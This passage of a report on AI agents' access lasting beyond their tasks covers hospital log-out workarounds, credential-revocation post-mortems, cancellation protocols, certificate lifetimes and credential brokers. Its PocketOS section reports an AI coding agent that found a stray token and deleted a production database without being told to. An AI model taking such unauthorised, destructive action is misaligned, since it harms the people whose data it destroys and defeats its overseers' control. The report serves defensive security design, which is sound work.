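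*What Challenges Do Developers Face About Checked-in Secrets in Software Artifacts?* (Basak, Neil and colleagues, 2023) analysed 779 questions that developers posted on three Stack Exchange sites between 2008 and 2021, and sorted them into 27 kinds of difficulty. The most common, with 149 questions, was where to keep the secrets a program needs when a team deploys it. Another 81 questions were about erasing a secret from a repository's history, which does not stop the secret from working. Only three were about setting up an external secret manager.

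For 44.3 per cent of the questions, the person asking never accepted an answer. Some may have received a good answer and not marked it, so this figure may overstate how often developers went without help. None of the 27 categories is about ending a credential's validity, partly because Basak and colleagues searched for questions about secrets stored in code. The study shows that developers struggled to put secrets in the right place, but it isn't evidence of how they felt about revoking them.

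The questions and interviews in these studies predate the wide use of coding agents, and Neil and colleagues barred their students from using AI assistants. A coding agent can now look up the missing command, test it and rewrite old code to use it, so learning a secret manager probably takes much less effort than it did. ITPro also reports that organisations increasingly use secret stores and automated rotation.

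The number of credentials has also grown. In the SANS survey, 76 per cent of organisations reported growth in machine identities, and 73 per cent were deploying agents or other automations that need credentials. Set-up has become easier, but approval has not. A coding agent can install a secret manager for the dependency agent's team, but it cannot decide whether the finance department should give that team access to its repository.

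### Automatic log-out in hospitals

Hospital computers often log staff out after a few minutes without activity, which is a form of clawback. If a session stays open, a passer-by can read patients' records, and a doctor can enter an order for the wrong patient. Researchers have studied for years how clinicians get round this protection.

For *Workarounds to Computer Access in Healthcare Organizations* (2015), Koppel, Smith and colleagues interviewed and observed hundreds of medical workers. At one hospital, sensors ended a session when the user walked away, so staff put Styrofoam cups over the sensors. At another, the most junior member of a medical team had to keep pressing the space bar on everyone's keyboard. In *A Qualitative Analysis of the Needs and Experiences of Hospital-based Clinicians*, staff describe the same tactic in operating theatres. The system for viewing scans can log them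 out after five minutes, so somebody has to jiggle the mouse, which keeps the session open in the way that keep-alives do on an agent platform.

One reason people keep access open is the time it takes to log in again. A physician told Koppel and colleagues about a dictation system that had a five-minute limit and took a minute to log in to each time. The physician estimated that logging in took almost an hour and a half of a 14-hour day, which would mean nearly 90 log-ins, or one every nine or ten minutes.

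Other workarounds have more to do with unfinished work than with time. Nurses at one hospital had to record the exact minute a patient entered the operating room, which was a two-minute walk from their computer. On paper, they had written the current time plus two minutes, but the new electronic system rejected future times. So they switched off the monitor but stayed logged in, moved the patient, and completed the entry when they came back.

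*Applying the Theoretical Domains Framework to identify barriers and targeted interventions* reports on a study of two Australian hospitals. At one, automatic log-out erased nurses' unsaved entries. Nurses there signed for medication before giving it, so the record could show a dose the patient had not yet received.

*Locked the Car, Why Not the Computer* (Mohammed, Chandran and colleagues, 2021) reports how often staff left sessions open in one wing of an English hospital. Of 36 unattended computers, 18 were unlocked. The researchers then put up reminders, emailed all staff and showed doctors quicker ways to lock the screen. Five months later, 15 of 62 were unlocked. Because the researchers made these changes together, nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from the quicker methods. The 13 junior doctors they interviewed often said they had expected to be back in a minute, feared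 losing unsaved work or thought they might not find another free computer.

A control that people have defeated can be worse than none. Smith (2016) argues in slides that the covered sensors left hospitals more exposed than before. The slides include no measurements, but the argument is plausible, since staff who expect a computer to log them out have less reason to log out themselves.

Two of these findings apply to agents. An inactivity timer can cut off access during a pause in the work, whether the user is a surgeon studying a scan or an agent waiting for overnight tests. People also falsify the signal that a control depends on. If a server renews the dependency agent's token only while the scheduler lists the run as open, a team that keeps losing access could leave finished runs open.

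The hospital findings on the burden of logging in again apply less well to AI agents. A clinician has to stop and type a password, but a program can request a new token in a fraction of a second with nobody waiting. The hospital evidence is therefore most relevant where a person has to approve the agent's access or repair an interrupted run. Even in hospitals, making it easier to log back in helps. In *Influences on Emergency Clinician Use of Health Information Exchange*, clinicians said that single sign-on, which let them open a patient's shared records with one click, encouraged them to use the system, and that frequent log-outs discouraged them.

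Hospital staff also face an urgency that most software teams don't, since a patient in surgery can't wait an hour for approval the way a library upgrade usually can. But developers often have more power to change the time limit. A nurse in *Medical and nursing clinician perspectives on the usability of the hospital electronic* complained that the IT department would not extend it. A developer who sets a token's lifetime can extend it without asking anyone. That change lasts until somebody reverses it, whereas keeping a hospital session open takes someone's effort all day.

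### Which reasons have the best support

Practitioners give, or researchers infer, six reasons for keeping access alive. Four of them match the four pressures against the reset, and two do not. The table ranks the six reasons by how many kinds of evidence support each one and whether anyone observed the behaviour itself.

| Reason, best supported first | Pressure | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Obtaining access and using the tools takes people's time and effort | Developers' convenience | Survey, interviews, observed tasks, hospital fieldwork |
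| Losing access interrupts unfinished work | Task continuity | Hospital fieldwork and interviews |
| Somebody has to review and approve access again | Re-provisioning | Survey answers about delay |
| Nobody is responsible for the credential | None of the four | Surveys, mostly indirect |
| Removing a credential might cause an outage | None of the four | SANS's own explanation of its results |
| Rebuilding environments costs machine time and money | Efficiency | None in these studies |

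Convenience comes first among the reasons because different kinds of evidence support it. Survey respondents said that colleagues bypass controls to save time, interviewees complained about the effort of adopting tools, and Neil and colleagues watched people leave the recommended route when it became difficult. The vivid evidence about interruptions comes from several hospitals, but nobody has observed software teams in the same way. A large survey figure supports approval as a reason, but it measures delays caused by periodic reviews, which aren't quite the same as having to ask for access before every task.

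Efficiency ranks last because none of these researchers asked about the cost of machines, and vendors' own measurements are better evidence of that cost. When Krause and colleagues' interviewees complained about "cost", they mainly meant their own working time.

A lack of ownership probably explains more cases where nobody ever set up a reset than cases where somebody abandoned one. In CyberArk's survey, 54 per cent of organisations said they discover unmanaged privileged accounts and secrets every week. Cloud Security Alliance's *The State of Non-Human Identity and AI Security* (2026) lists ownership among the long-standing problems that AI makes worse. The security company Oasis Security commissioned the survey it reports on, according to the Alliance's *Token Sprawl in the Age of AI* (2026). Neither result shows how many credentials stay active because they have no owner.

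SANS attributes the low rate of rotation to fear that changing a credential will break a service account and cause downtime. News reports of the survey give no percentage for this, so it may be the institute's interpretation rather than an answer respondents chose. The fear is reasonable when several programs share a credential. If the company's build system relies on the dependency agent's token, revoking the token on Monday evening stops that night's builds, and the person who revokes it may have no way to know that the build system was using it.

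A separate token for each agent would limit such an outage to that agent. Regular resets also reveal hidden dependencies early. If the token changes every Monday, a program that has borrowed it fails within a week, while somebody still remembers setting it up. After two years without a reset, nobody may know what else depends on the token, so leaving it alone looks safer.

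## Incidents in which access outlived its purpose

Some companies publish a post-mortem after a security incident, describing what went wrong and what they changed. A few of these explain why a credential still worked when its owner no longer wanted it to, which is rarely clear from scans and surveys. Two of the five incidents below involved AI agents and one involved an AI chatbot. The other two involved service accounts, whose credentials a company has to revoke in much the same way as an agent's. In three of the five, an emergency revocation after a leak failed, rather than a routine reset at the end of a task.

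### The publishing token that Cline thought it had revoked

In December 2025, the maintainers of Cline, an open-source coding agent, added a separate AI agent to sort the problem reports that users submit to Cline's public code repository. According to Cline's *Postmortem* (2026), this agent could only read the code and write to the reports. However, its job shared a build cache with the nightly job that published new versions of Cline and had Cline's publishing tokens. An outsider who exploited the shared cache could reach those tokens.

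Khan (2026), in *Clinejection*, describes reporting the problem privately on 1 January 2026, trying three more times to get an answer, and publishing it on 9 February. Within 30 minutes of publication, Cline removed the agent and began replacing its publishing tokens. It replaced the tokens for two marketplaces that distribute code-editor extensions. The third token was for npm, the registry from which developers download Cline's command-line tool, and there Cline deleted the wrong token. It then checked npm's page for the organisation's tokens, which showed none active, but that page did not list the exposed one.

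The next day, someone wrote anonymously to Khan claiming to have working credentials for npm and one of the marketplaces. Khan forwarded the message to Cline, which replied on 11 February that it had revoked every token issued earlier and had found no unauthorised releases up to 9 February. On 17 February, somebody used the old npm token to publish a version of the command-line tool that also installed an unrelated open-source program. This version stayed up for about eight hours before Cline replaced it and revoked the right token. The added program was not malicious, but someone with the token could have published malicious code.

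In this case, the cleanup was reported as successful but left some authority in place. The false report led Cline to dismiss a warning that was correct about npm, and to end its audit on the day it believed the danger had passed. Cline later told Khan that it should have investigated the warning more carefully. Testing whether the old token still worked on npm would have been a better check than reading a list.

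Cline describes the deletion as a mistake and names no pressure behind it. The evidence of a pressure behind the shared cache is slightly stronger. Khan advised Cline not to use caches in jobs that hold publishing credentials, because the integrity of a release matters more than a few minutes of build time. This suggests the cache was there to save time, but that is Khan's view of the benefit, and Cline doesn't say why it used a cache. Cline removed the cache from its publishing jobs, so they could evidently run without it.

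Withdrawing the sorting agent's own permissions after each report would not have protected the publishing tokens, because those permissions were already narrow. A reset would have had to cover the cache as well. The Hacker News (2026) reports that Cline has also switched to publishing to npm with OpenID Connect, a standard that lets the build system prove its identity for each release, so Cline no longer has to store a permanent token.

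### Trivy's incomplete rotation

Trivy is a security scanner that many companies run automatically whenever they build software. Its developer, Aqua Security, used a service account called aqua-bot to automate releases. In late February 2026, attackers stole a privileged token from this system. Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) gives the dates that followed:

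| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 1 March | The Trivy team disclosed the theft and rotated its credentials |
| 19 March | The attackers used credentials that still worked to publish malicious versions of Trivy, which the team removed about three hours later |
| 22 March | The attackers, who had regained access, published two more malicious versions and made internal code repositories public |

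The malicious versions collected credentials from the machines that ran them. *20 Days Later* (Proulx, 2026) reports that more than 10,000 automated jobs on GitHub refer to one of the affected components, although not all of them would have run it while it was compromised. Aqua told users to replace every secret that a possibly affected job could reach, so its failure to replace all of its own secrets created the same work for many other organisations.

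Aqua's explanation is that the rotation on 1 March was "not fully comprehensive". The public vulnerability record, reproduced in Mondoo's *CVE-2026-33634* (2026), adds that the team did not revoke all the credentials at the same time. It raises the possibility that the attackers used a token that still worked to obtain the new ones during the few days the rotation took.

These two explanations call for different remedies. If the team overlooked some credentials, it needed a fuller list. But if the attackers obtained the replacements as the team issued them, even a complete list would not have kept them out, and the team needed to revoke every old credential before issuing any new one. A company would face the same problem if the dependency agent's old token could open the store that holds its new one.

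Revoking everything first interrupts work. Proulx originally reported that nobody had replaced the aqua-bot token. Khan, who had also found the problem at Cline, then pointed out that one of Trivy's scheduled jobs had failed six times in a row between 28 February and 1 March before working again. Proulx corrected the article because the failures suggested that the team had replaced the token and that the job could not run until it received the new one. The interruption lasted about 36 hours, and at least 33 automated jobs used that token.

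This is the kind of outage that SANS thinks deters organisations from rotating credentials, but neither Aqua nor Proulx suggests that the team left other credentials alone to avoid more failures. Robert (2026), who followed the case in a series of posts, complains that Aqua did not disclose how many credentials it had missed or why. In *Trivy Security incident 2026-03-19 conclusion*, itaysk (2026) apologises that the project focused on delivering the best product and failed to protect its supply chain adequately. The apology fits Rasmussen's account of organisations drifting under pressure to produce, but it is too general to explain why particular credentials survived. Trivy is therefore, like Cline, an incomplete cleanup with no specific pressure named.

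The maintainers eventually reset every credential, which invalidated all earlier ones. Aqua also says it has tightened permissions and reduced its reliance on long-lived credentials.

An incomplete revocation still helps, provided nobody announces it as complete. Cline replaced two of its three publishing tokens, which closed off the marketplaces, including one that the anonymous writer claimed to be able to use. Robert concludes that a botched rotation is worse than none, because people believed for 18 days that Aqua had contained the attack. That false assurance was harmful, but Cline's experience counts against the general claim.

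### Four credentials that Cloudflare believed were unused

Cloudflare, which runs network and security services for websites, had a similar failure in 2023, before coding agents were common. That October, an intruder at Okta, a company that manages employee log-ins, obtained thousands of Cloudflare's credentials. According to *Thanksgiving 2023 security incident*, by Prince, Graham-Cumming and Bourzikas, Cloudflare meant to replace them all but left out one service token and three service accounts, which it mistakenly believed were unused. If "thousands" means at least 2,000, the company replaced at least 99.8 per cent of them.

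The intruder began testing the remaining credentials on 14 November, 27 days after the Okta breach, and entered Cloudflare's internal wiki and bug tracker the next day. An automated alert reached the security team on 23 November. The team disabled one of the service accounts 35 minutes later, and 48 minutes after that, it found and disabled a user account the intruder had created. The intruder's last known activity was on 24 November.

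That extra user account would have stayed active if Cloudflare had disabled only the service account. An agent can cause the same problem if it creates more credentials during a task.

The intruder viewed 202 wiki pages and 120 code repositories. Cloudflare could not confirm whether 76 of the repositories had left its systems, so it assumed they had. It found no effect on customers' data or systems. Even so, a large part of its technical staff worked on the response from 27 November to 5 January. They replaced more than 5,000 production credentials, examined 4,893 systems, and reinstalled and restarted every machine in the company's global network. Prince and colleagues write that the wiki pages, bug reports and code the intruder viewed suggested a search for details of the global network's design, security and management. They give this as the reason for the large response, since such details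 could have helped the intruder get further in.

Believing that a credential is unused is an odd reason to keep it, since revoking it should interrupt nothing. Perhaps Cloudflare staff thought the four credentials no longer worked, or belonged to systems the company had closed. TechTarget reported that the reason for the belief was unclear and that Cloudflare had not answered its questions by publication.

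The case fits best as a skipped reset, because the rule was to replace everything and the belief led to an exception. If the four were missing from a list that staff trusted, it would instead be another incomplete cleanup. Prince and colleagues don't give enough detail to decide. They mention no saving of time, money or effort, so the case isn't evidence for any of the four pressures.

In a separate incident, Cloudflare released a feature meant to show customers when each service token was last used, so that they could safely delete unused ones. The release accidentally overwrote other information about the tokens. This invalidated them and disrupted a wide range of products. Nothing connects this outage to the four missed credentials, but it makes the fear of breaking something by withdrawing access easier to understand.

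### A token left on a developer's machine

In April 2026 an AI coding agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the database of PocketOS, a start-up that makes software for car rental businesses. PocketOS kept the database with the hosting company Railway. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that the deletion led to a 30-hour outage.

The agent had been working on a routine task in a test environment, and nobody had told it to delete anything. It found a Railway token in a file on the developer's machine and used it to send the deletion request. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains and had not realised that it could also delete data. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) describes the token as long-lived and valid for the whole account.

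In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab gives Railway's explanation that customers could create tokens limited to a single project, but the process did not make clear which kind to choose, and "the path of least resistance" led to a token with more access than the work needed. This supports the idea that the token was too broad because that was convenient for developers, but it does not explain why the token was still valid. Abdelwahab mentions no step that would have withdrawn it after the domain work, so it seems nobody had set up a reset.

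Resetting the agent after its task would have been too late, because the damage happened during the task. PocketOS needed to revoke the token when the earlier domain work was finished, or run the agent on a clean machine without the developer's files, so that it couldn't find the token.

Railway recovered the data and now delays deletions requested by programs for 48 hours so that customers can undo them. Deletions made on its website already had this delay, but requests from programs had taken effect immediately. The delay limits the damage from a leftover token but doesn't make leftover tokens less likely. Railway also delayed the deletion of backups and promised to make the scope of each token clearer. Abdelwahab recommends connecting agents through Railway's MCP server, which uses short-lived tokens and leaves none on the disk. The advice is sensible, though it also promotes a Railway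 product, and an agent that finds an old account token in a file can still use it.

### Drift's tokens were still in use

Customers of Drift, an AI chatbot owned by the sales software company Salesloft, had given it OAuth tokens so that it could connect to their other systems. The Record reports that intruders had access to a Salesloft code account from March to June 2025. They later reached Drift's cloud environment and took the tokens. McDermott Will & Schulte's *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft* cites Google's finding that the intruders copied data from customers' Salesforce accounts between 8 and 18 August. The breach affected dozens of large organisations.

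Salesloft's published findings do not show that this was another case of leftover access. Drift was a running product, and a chatbot that answers visitors at any hour has a reason to stay connected. Some of the tokens may have belonged to customers who had stopped using it, but Salesloft does not say so. According to Help Net Security's *Salesloft Drift data breach*, the company also did not explain how the intruders entered the code account. The incident shows how much one store of standing tokens can expose. But without knowing when the tokens should have ended, we cannot class it under any of the three failures or use it as evidence of any particular pressure to keep access alive.

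Cloudflare, another affected customer, provides better evidence of leftover access. The stolen data included the text of its customers' support requests. Cloudflare searched that text, found 104 of its own API tokens and replaced them all, although it had seen no suspicious use of them. A customer who pastes a token into a support request needs it there only until the problem is solved, but the text stays in the archive, just as a password can stay in an agent's notes after a task ends.

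### Which pressures the post-mortems support

| Incident | How the reset failed | Why the access was still live | Pressure supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cline, 2026 | Cleanup reported success but missed a token | Cline deleted the wrong token and relied on an incomplete list | None for the token |
| Trivy, 2026 | Cleanup reported success but left valid credentials | The rotation was incomplete and took several days | None |
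| Cloudflare, 2023 | Four credentials skipped | A mistaken belief that they were unused | None |
| PocketOS, 2026 | Apparently no reset | Not explained | Developers' convenience, but only for the token's breadth |
| Drift, 2025 | Cannot be classified | Not explained | None |

None of these companies reports keeping a credential active to save machine time, to let a task continue or to avoid asking for approval again. This is only weak evidence that those pressures were absent, because a post-mortem usually covers only the period from the leak to the repair. Vaughan had to search NASA's archives to find the earlier decisions that made a risk seem normal, and a company trying to reassure its customers has little reason to publish that kind of history. Cline, for example, explains why its revocation failed but not why it had relied on a stored npm token.

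The explanations the companies give point to poor information. Cline relied on a page that left out the exposed token, Cloudflare was wrong about which credentials were in use, and PocketOS did not know what its token could do. They could have made these mistakes even if they had felt no pressure, so removing the burden of resets would not have been enough to prevent them.

Cline's account of its mistake is credible partly because it is embarrassing. The company had assured Khan in writing that its tokens were revoked, then admitted that one was not. Railway's account needs more caution because Railway and its customer each had an interest in how readers divided the blame, but both agree that the token gave more access than its job required.

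### What case reports can and cannot show

A single well-documented case can prove that a mechanism is real. Cline's post-mortem showed that a token can still work when an administrator sees no active tokens. An agent has also found and used a credential that a developer had saved for another purpose.

Case reports cannot show how common these failures are, because an incident becomes public only if somebody misuses the credential and the owner notices and decides to publish. Suppose 1,000 companies each leak a token, and 950 revoke it properly while 50 fail to. If thieves use ten of those 50 tokens and four of the affected companies publish post-mortems, all four reports will describe a failed revocation, although 95 per cent of the companies revoked their tokens. The same four reports could appear if 500 companies had failed to revoke their tokens and thieves had still used only ten, even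 though the failure rate would be ten times higher.

Writers who collect cases add a further selection of their own. Ganesan chose five incidents for *Agent Authenticator* because they involved coding agents or developers' credentials, had public analyses and illustrated different failures. Choosing cases this way helps identify mechanisms that a design should address, but it makes rare and common ones look equally frequent. The collection also contains little about why owners kept their credentials. Ganesan identifies long-lived tokens that worked from any machine as the root cause of a worm that spread by stealing publishing tokens in 2025 and 2026. That explains why the thefts succeeded, but not why developers had chosen such tokens.

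The failed revocations at Cline, Trivy and Cloudflare happened in emergencies, so they are also an uncertain guide to routine resets. A team that knows its credentials have leaked will probably give more attention to revoking them than to resetting the dependency agent's token on an ordinary Monday, but it may lack the practice that comes from weekly resets.

Successful resets rarely appear in this record. If a thief tries a token that expired last week, the service refuses the request and the owner has nothing to publish. Cloudflare's logs show that its intruder tried and failed to enter the company's Okta account and its customer dashboard, but readers know about those failures only because other attempts succeeded. Services that issue tokens could count attempts to use expired or revoked ones. Many of those attempts would come from harmless programs with outdated settings, like the Trivy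 job that failed six times, so someone would need to filter them out before treating the count as a number of prevented incidents.

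## Safeguards tested against these pressures

In three of these incidents, a company tried to revoke leaked credentials but left some working. After an ordinary task, a team may stop the agent without even trying to revoke its credentials.

### Whether stopping an agent ends its access

Zhu and Wang explain why the merge that the dependency agent queued with the build system can still go ahead after the team has cancelled the task, seen the agent's process exit and revoked its token.

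When a service acknowledges a cancellation, it confirms only that it will try to stop the work. MCP and A2A (a standard for passing tasks between agents) both treat cancellation as a request, because some of the work may have gone too far to stop. Ending the agent's process does not stop jobs that the agent has already handed to other machines. Revoking the token blocks later requests that use it, but the build system accepted this job in the afternoon and will not check the token again.

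The paper's remedy attaches a generation number to the authority behind each piece of work. Suppose this week's authority is generation 12. To end it, the server that issues permissions retires generation 12 in its permanent records and refuses to issue or extend permissions under it. However, the queued merge already carries the number 12.

Every resource that could act on a late request therefore has to reject it as well. When the code repository receives notice that generation 12 has ended, it records this and rejects any later request that depends on that generation, such as the merge the build system attempts at two in the morning. If the repository accepted such a request after the retirement but before it began rejecting them, it has to list the resulting action, but the protocol does not undo it.

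A message can also be in transit between two services while each correctly reports that it has no work waiting, so the protocol gives every handover its own identifier and accounts for it. A worker that also has a valid authorisation from another team can continue only if it explicitly switches to that one. A job that needed both teams' approval stops if it loses either approval.

Zhu and Wang tested the mechanism with a worker program that schedules an action, acknowledges a cancellation and then submits the action anyway:

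| What the test program did after the worker had scheduled the action | Runs | Late action |
|---|---|---|
| Cancelled the task | 2 | Accepted both times |
| Cancelled it and retired the authority at its source | 1 | Accepted |
| Did both and made the resource refuse the retired authority | 2 | Rejected both times |

Two further runs tested whether the resource would still reject an action attempted after the retirement. In one, the program had restarted and rebuilt its records. In the other, the process attempting the action had opened the records before the retirement. The resource rejected the action in both runs.

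The first three rows use the same kind of worker and action, so refusal at the resource explains the difference. But Zhu and Wang wrote the 17-case suite themselves, and it contacts no live provider. The resource is a local program, and the "actions" are inert records. No run tested token revocation alone, so their argument about it rests on reasoning. The tests show that the design works as intended, but they don't show how many real services could refuse requests by generation. If a service offers no way to list its outstanding work or refuse it, nobody can be certain that the old authority has ended.

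The dependency agent's team could get part of the benefit more simply by having the build system check, immediately before merging, whether the agent's authorisation is still current.

Late actions also occur in software that developers already use. *Stop Means Stop* (Sajjad Khan, 2026; not the Khan who reported the problem at Cline) tested six frameworks for building agents. In every framework, at least one kind of tool completed its action after the framework had reported the cancellation. Three of the frameworks cancelled cleanly when the tool's code allowed Python to interrupt it, so the outcome depended on a detail that the person pressing "cancel" would not normally see.

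Each of these failures let through only an action that was already under way, and the tools wrote to a log rather than an outside service. The repair in *Stop Means Stop* again works from outside the agent, as a gate that every action has to pass. The gate blocked the late actions in all six frameworks and added about a millisecond to each write, but it works only if the agent has no route around it.

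### Short lifetimes on the web

A person or program must order the retirement of old access before a resource will reject it. Expiry needs no such order, and web operators have more than a decade of experience with shortening expiry periods.

A web certificate is a credential that lets a browser check that it has reached the real site. Certificates normally lasted a year or more until Let's Encrypt, a free certificate authority, began issuing 90-day ones, according to EFF, a digital rights group that develops the renewal program Certbot. Let's Encrypt's *Certificate Lifetime Rationale and Plans* dates the 90-day certificates to its launch in 2015. Since January 2026, Let's Encrypt has also let anyone choose certificates that last 160 hours, just over six days.

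The short certificates exist partly because revocation is weak. Let's Encrypt's *6-day and IP Address Certificates are Generally Available* explains that many programs that rely on certificates remain vulnerable to a stolen key until the certificate expires. A thief who copies a site's key on the first day may have 90 days to use it under the default certificate, but less than seven under the short one.

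The industry is now making shorter certificate lifetimes compulsory. Techzine reports that the CA/Browser Forum, which sets the rules for certificate authorities, voted in April 2025 to reduce the maximum lifetime in stages, reaching 47 days on 15 March 2029. Let's Encrypt plans to set a slightly shorter maximum.

Certbot renews a certificate when a third of its lifetime remains, or half if the lifetime is under ten days. The lifetime therefore determines how often a site renews and how long its owner has to repair a renewal that keeps failing:

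| Lifetime | Status at Let's Encrypt | Renewals a year | Time left to repair a failed renewal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | Default since 2015 | 6 | 30 days |
| 64 days | Planned default in 2027 | 9 | 21 days |
| 45 days | Planned maximum by February 2028 | 12 | 15 days |
| 160 hours | Optional since January 2026 | 110 | 80 hours |

An owner might renew a certificate by hand once a year, but is unlikely to do it 110 times. EFF considers this an advantage because it pushes owners to automate renewal. According to Help Net Security's *Let's Encrypt rolls out 6-day and IP-based certificates*, Let's Encrypt says subscribers who have fully automated renewal should be able to switch to the short-lived certificates. It has no plan to make them the default.

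Few sites appear to have switched to six-day certificates. As of July 2026, the vast majority of certificates that Let's Encrypt issued still lasted 90 days. Let's Encrypt gives no figure, but the share of sites using the six-day option must be even smaller than the share of certificates, because each such site needs about 18 times as many certificates as a site using 90-day ones. If a tenth of certificates issued were six-day ones, fewer than one site in a hundred would be using them. The option had been open to everyone for only six months, so its use may grow.

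Expiry can also take a working site offline. If renewal of a six-day certificate starts failing at 6 p.m. on a Friday and somebody notices at 9 a.m. on Monday, they have 17 hours left to fix it. If Monday is a holiday and nobody notices until 9 a.m. on Tuesday, the certificate expired seven hours earlier. A 90-day certificate would easily have stayed valid through either weekend. The case for very short lifetimes would be stronger with a count of such outages before and after each time lifetimes were shortened.

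Certificate lifetimes have become shorter, contrary to the drift Rasmussen predicted, even though longer ones would save site owners effort. This is probably partly because site owners don't set the limit. Let's Encrypt's *Decreasing Certificate Lifetimes to 45 Days* describes the Forum's requirements as binding on all publicly trusted authorities, so an owner with a deadline can't get an exemption by trying another authority. A developer who chooses the lifetime of an agent's token has no such limit. A company could impose one by setting a maximum lifetime on the server that issues tokens and not letting development teams change it.

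But a website needs its certificate all the time, whereas the dependency agent needs access for an hour a week. Certificates show that short expiry can stay in use for years, but not that it ends access when a task ends. Renewal includes a check that the requester still controls the site's domain, and Let's Encrypt is reducing how long an earlier check remains valid. But nobody checks whether the site is still needed, so a forgotten site can keep its certificate indefinitely through automatic renewal, just as an idle agent can keep its access.

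### Tokens for build jobs

A build job is a closer equivalent to an agent's episode, since it starts, needs access to a company's cloud account for a few minutes and ends. *Establishing Workload Identity for Zero Trust CI/CD* (Avirneni, 2025) describes how companies used to store a cloud password or key in the build system to provide this access. Replacing or revoking it meant manual work across several teams.

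With workload identity, a job gets short-lived credentials by proving its identity, so the team doesn't have to store a permanent secret for the next job. The build platform gives the job a signed statement that names its code repository, branch and workflow. The job sends this statement to the cloud provider, which checks the signature and issues credentials for a role if a rule allows the job to use it.

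SPIFFE, an open standard, makes this less dependent on one build platform. A program on the machine checks details such as which container image is running, then issues a document that proves the job's identity. In Avirneni's example, the document is valid for one hour.

A team that uses workload identity has no token to revoke after each run and doesn't have to request access again every Monday. This relieves two of the pressures on a reset, developers' convenience and re-provisioning. The team still has to maintain a rule for each repository or workflow, and a rule can stop matching when the team reorganises its build jobs. After repairing several broken rules, a team may be tempted to write a single rule that covers every repository, which would bring back broad access even though each token remained short-lived.

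The rule also stays in place after the job ends. If the company stops using the dependency agent and forgets the rule, no working token remains, but anyone who can run a matching job can obtain a new one. Someone still has to delete the rule, which is easier to find than copies of a secret because it exists in one known place.

Avirneni gives reasons to expect that teams will find temporary credentials easier to manage than stored secrets, but doesn't measure how long teams keep using them. Cline did adopt temporary credentials for publishing to npm, but only recently and after an attack.

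### Keeping the credential away from the agent

Workload identity works only with services that accept its proofs of identity. In the scan of MCP servers, most with an identifiable credential type were set up to use a fixed key. A credential broker can work with services that use fixed keys because it can hold the key on the agent's behalf.

Suppose the dependency agent runs in Claude Code's cloud and is ready to push its changes to GitHub. According to Anthropic, the Git program on the agent's machine has only a limited substitute credential. Anthropic's proxy, outside that machine, verifies the substitute and swaps it for the customer's real GitHub token. The proxy also restricts the agent's pushes to the session's current branch and its GitHub API requests to repositories attached to the session, even if the real token covers others.

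When the proxy handles the log-in, developers don't need to create a token for the agent, which is less work than pasting one into the settings. This matters because, as NIST's August 2026 blog post *Back to the Future* observes, giving an agent a long-lived key is often the fastest way to get a first version running. For consumer products, the post warns that people will keep sharing credentials with agents unless the secure way is also easy.

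OpenAI offers a more general broker for agents in its hosted sandboxes. For a GitHub token, it works as follows:

1. The team puts the token in a vault, a store outside the agent's instructions and configuration, and names "api.github.com" as the only host that may receive it.
2. The team's program attaches the vault to a new session. Inside the sandbox, the variable that would normally contain the token contains a placeholder.
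3. The agent writes an ordinary request to GitHub and includes the placeholder.
4. A network proxy recognises the approved host, replaces the placeholder with the real token and forwards the request over an encrypted connection.

If the agent prints the variable or writes it in its notes, only the placeholder appears. A separate list controls which hosts the sandbox may contact. Even if that list lets the agent reach another website, the proxy would not supply the token there. Anthropic has a similar setting that limits a secret to requests for listed hosts. Docker's *Manage credentials* describes a proxy that does the same for agents in sandboxes on a developer's own computer.

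The placeholder works in the header of a web request, but a program can't use it to calculate a digital signature inside the sandbox. For that, OpenAI advises keeping the credential in the customer's own application and offering the agent the operation as a tool. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* adds that when customers run the sandbox themselves, the agent's code can still read the key used to connect to OpenAI. That key permits only the connection, so a thief could do much less with it than with the customer's main key.

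However, the broker's own credential may last for years. Both companies' vaults accept fixed tokens, and Anthropic's *Authenticate with vaults* covers API keys and personal access tokens. If the dependency agent's team puts a permanent GitHub token in a vault, GitHub will accept that token all week, just as before, and a scan of tokens would still count it as never expiring. A broker also gathers many credentials in one place, and the Drift breach shows how much a thief can gain from such a store.

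A broker still helps because the token never enters the sandbox, so a snapshot, log file or old note can't preserve it. In the earlier example, a one-hour token remained usable for 40 minutes after a 20-minute run, and anyone who had copied it could use it from any machine during that time. With a broker, the permanent token stays valid at GitHub for all 10,080 minutes of the week, but the agent can use it only through the proxy while its session is running.

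If PocketOS had kept its Railway token in a broker and given its agent no access to the developer's files, the agent would not have found a token. But if the company had attached the same token to the agent's session and approved requests to Railway, the agent could still have sent the deletion. Hiding a credential doesn't reduce what it allows, so the broker also has to check the requests or hold a token with narrower permissions.

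Deleting an agent's vault entry is not enough to retire the agent. OpenAI warns that deletion doesn't revoke the original token with its provider or stop a running session. A replacement secret for an OpenAI sandbox takes effect only in a new session. Anthropic's vaults check for changes periodically, so a replacement or deletion reaches running sessions without a restart. With either company, a team that wants to disable the token itself should revoke it with GitHub.

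Brokers also do little to secure the dormant agents with unsigned webhooks that Arrakis found, because the proxy would add the real credential even if an outsider started the session.

### A lasting identity with short-lived authority

Some people object to resets because agents need continuity, the need OpenAI cited when it announced the Ona acquisition. An agent that starts from scratch every time would also have no history for anyone to examine and no approvals to build on.

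Official guidance leaves open whether an agent's identity should be fixed or last only for a task. In February 2026, NIST's *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* asked companies for their views on a planned demonstration project. This was one of its questions, according to *Shaping the future of AI security*, a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells.

A company can avoid this choice by giving the agent a lasting identity record and granting its access separately for each task. The dependency agent's record would include its owner, its purpose, links to its notes and run history, and the access it may request, such as write access to one branch of one repository for up to two hours during a scheduled run. When the agent identifies itself on Monday, the server checks its request against the record, which stays in place after the run, and issues a token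 that expires by that night.

SPIFFE already works like this for ordinary programs. Avirneni explains that a program keeps the same name through restarts and moves between machines, while the documents that prove the name are temporary. The name gives no access by itself, and a separate policy sets what the program may do. The NIST blog post likewise recommends that agents have their own identifiers and that short-lived agents have equally short-lived credentials.

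Surapani and colleagues would go further and check authority at every action, because a valid token shows who is calling but not whether anyone delegated that particular operation. The server could then approve the dependency agent's version change but refuse its request, in the same session, to delete a branch. A stricter check also has more chances to interrupt the work wrongly.

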